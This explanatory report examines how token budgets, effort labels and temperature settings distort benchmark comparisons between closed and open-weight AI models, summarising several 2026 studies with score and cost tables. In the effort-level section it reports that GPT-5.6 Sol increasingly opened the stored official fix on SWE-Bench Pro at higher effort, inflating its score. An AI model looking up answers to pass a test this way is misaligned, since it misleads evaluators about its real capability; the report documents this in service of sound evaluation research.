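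| 1 million tokens | 40% | 25% | A leads by 15 points |
| 3.2 million tokens | 42.5% | 42.5% | Tie |
| 10 million tokens | 45% | 60% | B leads by 15 points |

Each ranking is correct for its own budget. The comparison becomes misleading when an evaluator reports only one of them as the difference between the models, or gives the models different budgets. If A is expensive and gets 1 million tokens while B gets 10 million, B appears to lead by 20 points. With both models at A's budget, A leads by 15 points (the model term), and the larger budget adds 35 points to B's score (the settings term).

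### The AI Security Institute study

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured these curves for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In the main experiment, three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) attempted five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The study also reused data from two of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks (hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find) with up to 50 million tokens each. In the other, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens.

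Each model ran every task five times independently, under two conditions in the main experiment. In one, the software only confirmed that it had saved each submitted answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run stopped if a separate model classified three or more consecutive submissions as equivalent. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model being tested.

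The budgets covered input, output and reasoning tokens. Each call could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a numeric limit on reasoning, so evaluators can't repeat this setting on it.

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their largest budgets with scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow. The last column of this table is calculated from the others.

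| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 advanced math problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
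| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

*The usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are the upper ends of estimated ranges.*

The gain on TerminalBench was small because the largest budget was only about 1.4 times the usual one. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, nearly doubling the usual budget produced almost no gain.

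Leaderboards for these two benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert the limits to tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns took about 34 times as many tokens, which is roughly what one would expect when each call includes the whole conversation so far.

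The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is large but uncertain. With 12 problems, it amounts to between one and two more problems solved per run, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. The newer models may also have been trained on some of these problems, because the problems are from the public part of the benchmark.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain comes partly from extra attempts. Models could keep submitting answers to a question, rather than the usual one, and gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Even without feedback, a run scored if any submission was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. A larger budget would probably help less than the table suggests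 under the usual one-answer rule.

HealthBench's curve is flat for a different reason. Without feedback, every run ended because the model kept repeating itself, and with feedback, only 0.5% of runs reached the 10-million-token budget. The curve shows that these models, under these instructions, soon stopped producing new answers, but millions of tokens of further work might still have been useful.

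Readers usually can't tell what token budget was used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that describe evaluations on the seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget. For Humanity's Last Exam, Moonshot AI stated that its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking could use 96,000 thinking tokens, with at most 48,000 per step. Google and xAI gave no limit for the same test in their announcements of the closed models Gemini 3 and Grok 4.

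### Newer models and large budgets

Newer models scored higher at the largest budget on every benchmark, although the trend was very weak on HealthBench. On some benchmarks, they also gained more from each increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once it had begun to solve tasks, and correlated that slope with the model's release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that the slopes exactly followed the order of release. The correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks tested this way. Each correlation except the capture-the-flag one is based on six models.

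Newer models also tended to begin solving tasks at smaller budgets, so their curves should usually start above those of older models, with the gap widening as the budget grows. If so, a test with a small budget would often identify the better model but understate its lead.

The gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and getting more consistent results. On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs. They also solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. Extra budget seems to matter more for newer models mainly because they can use it to solve tasks that older models rarely solve.

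A curve can level off whether a model gets stuck early in a task or completes most of it. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing few of the steps, apparently because it could go no further. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in the study, levelled off after completing most of them.

### Several attempts within the same budget

Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. On average, the best later result beat the first submission by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further attempts added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without. It had a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically clear effect on the other three.

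Whether such feedback is fair depends on how the evaluator expects the model to be used. A programmer can often test a model's code and have the model try again if it fails. Someone who asks an expert question usually doesn't have the answer, so the score with feedback is a poor guide to the results that person would get.

An evaluator can also divide a token budget among separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score was 41.7% with one run and 60.6% with ten, using 5 million tokens in total either way. Two evaluators could therefore report the same model, questions and token budget on this benchmark and still differ by about 19 points. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget raised the average score by only 2.8 points.

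The curves in these comparisons cross. Ten short runs overtook one long run at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

### What is known about open-weight models

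The study tested 12 models, all closed, so any conclusion about open-weight models is an inference. If open-weight models behave like closed models released some months earlier, tests with small token budgets would understate the closed models' lead on long mathematical, command-line and cybersecurity tasks. Allowing many separate runs would then probably narrow the lead, since older models gained more from them. But the analogy between open-weight and older closed models is weak, because the trends come from only two companies' models, and developers of open-weight models may train them differently.

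Repeating the study on open-weight models would also require changing its design for some of them. GPT-OSS-120B has a context window of 131,072 tokens. If the software waited until 130,000 tokens before summarising, the model would have only about 1,000 left for its next response, while the other models had 16,000 for reasoning. Summarising earlier would solve this, but the open model would then work with less of its history than the closed ones.

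Yang and colleagues tested larger token budgets directly. They gave five low-cost models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5, Qwen3-Next-80B and MiniMax M2.5, up to four times the usual allowance, which was 131,072 tokens for a math or programming problem and 393,216 for an agent task. These figures count only output tokens, so they can't be compared with the AI Security Institute's figures, which are in the millions.

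A larger token budget didn't reliably raise scores. In one procedure, models could use four times the usual budget to produce three answers and choose between them. This raised the average score by 4.0 points in mathematics but lowered it by 8.6 in programming. On 160 office-style tasks in simulated apps, the models drafted several plans and carried out one, and their average fell by 4.6 points. On the 30 command-line tasks, the average didn't change for the three models tested.

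The allowance was only a maximum, and a model could use fewer tokens when it was allowed more. On the app tasks, MiniMax cost an average of 9.4 cents per task with the ordinary allowance and 0.2 cents with four times as much. The price per token was the same, so the drop came from using far fewer tokens. Most of its runs failed while it was drafting or choosing a plan, before starting the task, and its score fell from 11.9% to zero. An evaluator who recorded only the allowance would conclude that extra computation had hurt MiniMax, although the model had used much less computation.

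In programming, much of the loss came from how the software handled failures. If a model didn't name a usable choice among its three programs, the software submitted nothing. When Yang and colleagues rescored the saved programs under a rule that submitted the first non-empty one in such cases, the loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of 100 problems but originally submitted a correct one for only 55. The new rule raised that to 78. McFadyen and colleagues' curves without feedback count any correct submission, so they are more comparable to the 88 than to the 55.

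These results don't provide the missing curves for open-weight models, because the procedure changed along with the allowance. On the command-line tasks, all four open-weight models named above scored zero with the ordinary allowance, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 of 30. Those zeros don't show how the open-weight models would score with ten times the allowance.

### Why a token is not a common unit

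Even an equal token budget doesn't give every model the same amount of text, because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, split the same text differently. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to eight models while building software that chooses a model for each request. Requests that needed only one call took 2.0 times as many input tokens on the open-weight Qwen-3.5-9B as on OpenAI's GPT models, and 0.99 times as many on Kimi-K2.5, which is also open-weight. With the same budget, Qwen could therefore read only about half as much text as a GPT model, while Kimi could read about the same amount.

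Token counts can also differ because of the interface. Across all requests, Kimi averaged 1,350 input tokens and the GPT models about 3,000. Agarwal and colleagues trace this difference to their test software, which required a tool call in every request. Kimi's interface didn't enforce the requirement, so on one group of long tasks Kimi made a median of 2 calls, compared with 21 for every other model. A reader who saw only the averages might think Kimi had a much more efficient tokenizer.

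A developer can change the tokenizer from one version to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as on Opus 4.6, depending on the content. Measurements by others came out near the top of that range or above it:

- Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, used over a million requests from OpenRouter customers who had switched models, and found an increase of 32% to 45%. The texts before and after the switch were not identical, so Summerville compared Anthropic's counts with a fixed count based on characters.
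- Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, gave both models the same text and got 7,335 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 5,039 on Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46.

If Opus 4.7 uses 1.33 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same text, a budget of 10 million tokens on Opus 4.7 covers about as much text as 7.5 million on Opus 4.6. Keeping the budget fixed would therefore make the test slightly harder for the newer model. The difference between developers can be larger. TensorZero, which makes software for language model applications, reports in *Stop comparing price per million tokens* that input with many tool definitions costs 5.3 times as much on Opus 4.7 as on GPT-5.4. The list price is only twice as high, which implies that Opus 4.7 uses about 2.65 times as many tokens.

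The effect on scores is probably modest in most cases. If a score rises by 9 points for each tenfold increase in budget, as on TerminalBench, halving the budget lowers the score by about 9 × log₁₀(2), or 2.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives 0.3 points. A doubling of token counts could therefore decide a close ranking but not explain a gap of 20 points, unless the model's score was rising much more steeply at that budget than the scores of the closed models in the study.

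Counting characters would avoid the problem for text the evaluator can see. Summerville's fixed count, for example, treats every four ordinary characters as one token. But the evaluator can't count the characters in a closed model's hidden reasoning, because the developer provides only a token count.

The computation needed to produce a token also differs between models. As a rule of thumb, it is about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses, and many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Qwen3-Next-80B has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so a token takes roughly 6 billion operations. The smaller Qwen-3.5-9B uses all of its 9 billion parameters, so a token takes about 18 billion operations. Processing a long conversation adds to both figures.

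Researchers don't agree on what to hold equal. Yang and colleagues list 11 earlier studies of extra computation. Three measured budgets in arithmetic operations, five in tokens and two in dollars, and some used more than one unit. Counting operations is practical for open-weight models, whose size is public. Developers of closed models often don't publish the number of parameters, so an outside evaluator can't check whether a closed and an open model received the same computation. Some evaluators, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use weighted token budgets instead.

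## Effort settings that do not mean the same thing

An effort setting influences how much a model reasons, whereas an output cap or a total token budget cuts the reasoning off. Developers use similar labels for their effort settings but have no common scale, so running two models at "high" may not treat them equally. Some interfaces also don't run the level the evaluator asked for.

### From numbers to labels

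Google and Anthropic both used to let evaluators set a token limit on reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists a range from 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Claude 4.5 and earlier models, setting a token limit is the only way to turn reasoning on, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*.

Newer models set effort with labels instead of a token budget. Google introduced thinking levels with Gemini 3 and still accepts a token budget on those models, but warns of "unexpected performance" on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic deprecated the token budget on its Claude 4.6 models, and from Claude 4.7 onwards its API rejects any request that includes one. OpenRouter accepts a token budget for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it, so the same request succeeds there without any limit.

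Numeric limits gave evaluators something to hold equal, although they never guaranteed equal reasoning, since a model could stop well short of its limit and Gemini could also exceed it. Effort labels don't give evaluators a comparable quantity. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes thinking levels as relative guidelines. On Claude, effort also affects the visible answer and tool use. The model tends to make fewer tool calls at lower levels, so on agent tasks the setting changes how the model works as well as how long it reasons.

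A label can change meaning from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Between companies there is even less reason to expect a match, because developers create the levels in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, list several of these methods for open-weight models:

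- OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to follow effort keywords in its instructions.
- Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget set for each problem.
- Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its Inkling model with an effort value on a continuous scale and a cost for every token.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 models reason until the software interrupts them at a set limit.

### What each model receives

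Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has one effort scale, from none to max, and translates each level into a setting that the model's interface accepts. This table shows some of the translations as of November 2026.

| Model | Weights | Default | Evaluator asks for none | Evaluator asks for low | Evaluator asks for max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | medium | Error | low | max |
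| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | medium | Still reasons | low | max |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | medium | No reasoning | low | high |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | high | Still reasons | low | xhigh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | high | No reasoning | Runs as high | max |
| Kimi K3 on Together | Open | max | Default applies | low | max |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Together | Open | Not listed | Default applies | low | high |

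*Together is a company that hosts open-weight models. The default for Kimi K3 is the one on Moonshot AI's own interface. "xhigh" means extra high.*

Default effort settings range from no reasoning on Mistral Medium 3.5 to max on Kimi K3. An evaluator who requests low effort on every model doesn't always get it. Mistral Medium 3.5 has only two settings, none and high, so Inspect changes low to high. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Inspect sends low, but DeepSeek's servers run it as high. According to UK AISI, DeepSeek plans to change this.

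Even when the interface applies the requested effort level, the model may not reason. In GPT-5.6, the level is a ceiling, so the model can use no reasoning tokens on a question it judges easy, even at a high setting. Claude always reasons at xhigh and max, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

Claude 3.7 to 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 receive a number of reasoning tokens instead of an effort label. Inspect sends 4,096 tokens for low, 10,000 for medium, 16,000 for high and 32,000 for xhigh or max. OpenRouter sends 20% of the output cap for low, 50% for medium and 80% for high. With an output cap of 64,000 tokens, "high" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore means 51,200 reasoning tokens through OpenRouter and 16,000 through Inspect's direct connection to Anthropic. Lowering the cap to 10,000 would reduce OpenRouter's figure for "high" to 8,000.

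Effort and reasoning can also be separate settings. Claude Opus 4.8 defaults to high effort with reasoning off, according to Anthropic's documentation. An evaluator who kept the defaults on both Anthropic's and Moonshot AI's interfaces would compare Opus 4.8 without reasoning to Kimi K3 at maximum effort.

It can be hard to find out which level a past evaluation used. For Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI lists the default as "adaptive", meaning that the model chooses, while Anthropic lists it as high. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the default is xhigh, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. OpenRouter ignored its standard effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, so in earlier studies that relied on that setting, these models didn't run at the chosen level. OpenAI's interface makes checking easier. When Moon sent requests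 to the three GPT-5.6 models without an effort level, each response listed the effort as medium.

### When a limit doesn't change the reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning makes models less prone to cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The study used 30 short management scenarios and reasoning limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Kraishan sent every request through OpenRouter and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used.

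| Model | Weights | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | Open | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

*Mean reasoning tokens per call.*

Claude's reasoning grew with the token limit and never exceeded it. GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens at every limit. Kraishan explains that OpenRouter converts the limit to an effort level for OpenAI's models, so the three requests produced about the same amount of reasoning. The scenarios may also have been too easy for a higher level to make a difference. The limit did not cap reasoning in the two open-weight models. At 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's went over it, and both models reasoned for more than 1,000 tokens on average even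 when Kraishan asked for none.

A report that gave only the settings would show the same 1,024-token limit for all four models, but DeepSeek-R1 used 13 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.1. If more reasoning helps, these settings favoured the open-weight models. Kraishan avoided the problem by analysing the tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable decline in bias as reasoning increased. The limit was missing because of the hosting service, so an evaluator running DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines could have enforced one.

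Stating a token limit in the prompt may not work either. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, gave 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test to the open-weight Qwen3-14B, with stated limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens. The median length of its reasoning was about 3,740 tokens at the smallest limit and 3,925 at the largest. It kept to the 512-token limit only 1.9% of the time.

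Carlon and colleagues also found that a higher effort level can be less accurate under a tight token limit. They let OpenAI's GPT-OSS models finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut off the same model's high-effort reasoning at the same length and took the model's leading answer at that point. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. High effort could score higher when the model had enough tokens to finish reasoning.

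### Eight models at several effort levels

Sun and colleagues tested four closed models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5) and four open-weight ones (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) on four benchmarks, changing only the effort level. Each model attempted the 30 AIME 2026 math problems ten times per effort level and the GPQA questions four times. It attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro only once per level, because repeating them would have cost too much.

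Higher effort usually raised the total score, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, this happened to all eight models between their lowest and highest levels. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Sun and colleagues caution that some of these losses are noise, because each task ran only once. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 tasks at either effort level, about 13 results would change between two runs by chance alone, as many as changed for Sol. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur about 58% of the time. The drop from 76 to 73 is therefore no evidence that xhigh is either worse or better than high.

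As a check, Sun and colleagues analysed another set of 113 programming tasks, with four runs per task at each effort level, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved fewer tasks at xhigh (85) than at high (90), gaining 7 and losing 12. But across this set, losses were about as frequent as chance would produce, so they don't claim that higher effort made the models less able to solve particular tasks.

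Effort has a much clearer effect on cost. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest in the most extreme case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by about 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the number of calls per task also rose from about 15 to 28. Switching reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks it could solve at any level, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

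Higher effort also led some models to look up the answer more often instead of working it out. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a model can find the official fix in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Low effort | Xhigh effort | Gain |
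|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 61.4% | 77.3% | 15.9 points |
| Corrected version | 59.1% | 59.1% | 0 |

With only 44 tasks, the true gain could be far from zero. But an evaluator using the original version would have credited Sol's better score to extra reasoning, when much of it probably came from looking up the fix. At their highest tested effort level, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version.

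### How the choice of level changes the gap

Sun and colleagues' results also show that the gap between a closed and an open-weight model depends on the rule for choosing effort. The table below, calculated from their scores, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Kimi K3. A positive number means Sol leads.

| Rule for choosing effort | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at low | +31.0 | +6.8 | −1.1 |
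| Both at high | +10.7 | +0.8 | +4.5 |
| Highest level tested (Sol xhigh, Kimi max) | +9.0 | −1.2 | +9.0 |
| Default level (Sol medium, Kimi max) | +7.0 | −3.6 | +3.4 |

On the AIME problems, Sol leads by 31 points when both models run at low effort and by 7 at their defaults. Most of that change comes from Kimi K3, which scored 65.7% at low and 89.0% at high, a difference too large to be noise. Kimi may depend more on long reasoning, or its "low" setting may allow less of it, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two.

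On GPQA, which model leads depends on the choice of rule, but all the gaps are small enough that the models could be equally good. The Terminal-Bench gaps are even less certain, because each score has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points. Kimi K3 ran more slowly through Together, so Sun and colleagues gave it five times the usual time limit on Terminal-Bench, with the same limit at every effort level. Some of Kimi's drop from 80.9% at high to 73.0% at max could come from runs that exceeded the limit.

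### The same level, stated and unstated

Moon tested whether omitting the effort level makes a difference. On July 18, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 30 AIME problems five times with effort set to high and five times with no level given. Sonnet 5's documented default is also high, and Anthropic says that stating the default produces "exactly the same behavior" as omitting it.

| | Effort stated as high | Effort omitted | Difference (95% interval) |
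|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 | +1.3 points (−2.7 to +4.7) |
| Mean cost per call | 8.03 cents | 7.00 cents | +1.03 cents (+0.20 to +1.97) |
| Median cost per call | 4.17 cents | 4.09 cents | +0.08 cents |

The accuracy result is what we'd expect if the two settings were identical, but 30 problems are too few to show that they are. The interval allows for a gain of almost 5 points or a loss of almost 3. Five attempts at each problem give a better estimate for that problem but don't add new problems. To narrow the interval to about 1 point either way, Moon would have needed roughly 400 problems of similar difficulty. Sonnet 5 also got more than 90% right in both conditions, which left little room for improvement.

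Calls that stated the level cost 15% more on average, and the interval excludes zero. The difference may still be due to chance, because a few very long responses can shift the average. The most expensive call cost 59 cents, while the medians were almost the same. Moon also always queued the call with the stated level before its partner, so a temporary change in Anthropic's service could have affected one condition more than the other. Moon therefore treats the result as a description of that day's session, not as a general effect of stating the level.

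Both conditions probably ran at high effort, so neither result shows that high effort is useless. If Anthropic's description is right, the experiment shows how far two runs of the same model at the same level can differ. Two different models that scored 2 or 3 points apart on these 30 problems could easily be equally good.

### Maximum effort for every model

An evaluator could avoid translating between labels by running every model at its highest level. This removes the differences between defaults, and no developer could complain that the evaluator had chosen a low level for its model. It also suits readers who want to know the best result each company's effort control can produce, whatever the cost.

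Running every model at its highest effort level doesn't give the models the same amount of reasoning. The highest level is max on Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh on Grok 4.7 and high on Gemini 4 Argon, and none of these labels stands for a number of tokens. Price can also prevent an evaluator from using the highest level on every model. Sun and colleagues ran the open-weight models at max but stopped at xhigh for the closed ones because max was too expensive.

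The highest level isn't always the best one either. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97.3% on the AIME problems at high effort and 95.3% at max, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at high, and that max often adds only a small gain. It also warns that Claude Opus 4.7 can overthink some tasks at max. An evaluator who wants each model's best score would have to test several levels, preferably on different questions from those used for the final score, because picking the highest of several noisy scores makes a model look better than it is.

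Higher effort also needs a larger output cap, or more responses may be truncated. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at xhigh or max effort.

Even with a large enough cap, a company may offer a setting that makes the model do more work on a question than the top effort level does. GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models have a separate "pro" mode, which uses more tokens to give more reliable answers to difficult questions. UK AISI notes that pro mode is independent of the effort level, so an evaluator can run GPT-5.6 at maximum effort with pro mode on or off.

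## Temperature when some models do not let it be set

Temperature influences which token a model picks at each step. Evaluators used to run every model in a comparison at the same temperature, often zero, but many recent closed models no longer let them set it. When evaluators compare one of these models with an open-weight model, they may therefore choose the open-weight model's temperature without knowing the closed model's.

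### What the number does

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The software converts these scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
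|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | Under 0.0001 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 makes the weakest token about three times less likely. The effect adds up over a long response. If the same choice comes up ten times, the chance that the model never picks the weakest token is 39% at 1 and 74% at 0.6.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software simply takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

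Many interfaces also have a setting called top-p. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, the software ranks the tokens from most to least likely, adds up their probabilities and cuts off the list when the total reaches p. With top-p at 0.8 and the scores above, two tokens remain at a temperature of 1, because the first has a probability of only 0.67. At a temperature of 0.6, the first token has a probability of 0.82, so only that token remains and the model chooses it, as it would under greedy decoding. Two evaluators who report the same temperature can therefore sample quite differently if their top-p values differ.

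### Why zero temperature does not guarantee identical outputs

Greedy decoding would always give the same response if the token scores were exactly the same each time, but they often aren't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and how many it processes at once can affect that order. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

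Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured this with a counting task. They gave models a row of identical items, asked how many there were, and estimated the longest row each model usually counted correctly. They then repeated the measurement five times around that length for ten models. Nine had no temperature control, and the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature zero for comparison.

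A temperature of zero did not make Sonnet 4.6 deterministic. Its five runs were all right or all wrong at only 83% of the lengths, while independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed at about 87%. Its estimated limit ranged from 370 to 424 items, the widest relative spread of any model in the test. Results from one model can't show that a temperature of zero makes results less stable.

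Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, reached a similar result with a different method. They tested three multi-step problem-solving procedures with GPT-4.1 Nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on arithmetic puzzles, science problems and sonnet writing. The middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases a wider one. Two of the nine combinations of procedure and task were uninformative because one always scored 100% and the other always scored zero.

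Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that random token choice isn't enough to explain the variation. This is limited evidence about reasoning models, because GPT-4.1 Nano is not one and the procedures call it many times, which gives a small early difference many chances to grow. The paper also lists randomness in the procedures themselves and the way providers group requests as possible causes of the variation.

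### Which interfaces accept a temperature

Dai and Fan wanted to run all 205 models in their catalogue at zero temperature, but they could not set the temperature for 33 of them. Of these, 27 were from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google. All 33 are closed, so the restriction affects only the closed side of a comparison with open-weight models. They make up only 16% of the catalogue, but Dai and Fan note that leaving out OpenAI's reasoning models alone would have removed much of the frontier.

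Another 25 models didn't accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. A seed helps an evaluator repeat a run at temperatures above zero, but like greedy decoding, it can fail to reproduce the run if the scores change.

The rules differ between developers and even between models from the same developer.

| Model and interface | Effect of setting a temperature | Date |
|---|---|---|
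| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family | Error | 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Error | 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Possible error | October 7, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Works | November 3, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | None | July 21, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot AI's interface | Error unless the value is 1.0 | Late 2026 |
| Kimi K3 on NVIDIA's interface | Works from 0 to 1 | Late 2026 |
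| DeepSeek's thinking mode | None | Mid-2026 |

*The rows dated only 2026 come from Dai and Fan's catalogue.*

Anthropic restricted temperature settings in steps. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accepted either a temperature or a top-p value but not both, so evaluators could not use the settings DeepSeek used for its small R1 models, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Claude Opus 4.7, launched on April 16, 2026, does not support temperature at all. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), code written for Haiku 4.5 can break on Haiku 5.5 for this reason, among others. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature, but text written at a non-default value may lack Anthropic's watermark, so two runs at different temperatures might also differ in whether their text is watermarked.

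Google (2026) deprecated temperature and top-p on July 21, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash. The API ignores both settings on that model, and Google says future generations will return an error instead. The change applies to all later Gemini releases, which should include Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13. Google suggests that developers who want more consistent output write explicit rules into the model's instructions. An evaluator who did this would replace a difference in temperature with a difference in prompts.

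Older Gemini models offer only a partial way around the rule. Since September 18, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. In a May 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a user reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash still responded to temperature through the API, although Google advised against changing it. On October 8, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An evaluator who reran an old script unchanged after that date would have got a different model and lost the temperature setting.

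### Refused settings and ignored settings

When an interface rejects a temperature setting, the request fails, so the evaluator finds out at once and cannot publish a result with a setting that never applied. Users of Cursor, a programming tool, got this error when they tried Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud. Cursor explained in a thread on its forum, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, that its software was still sending a temperature that the model no longer accepted.

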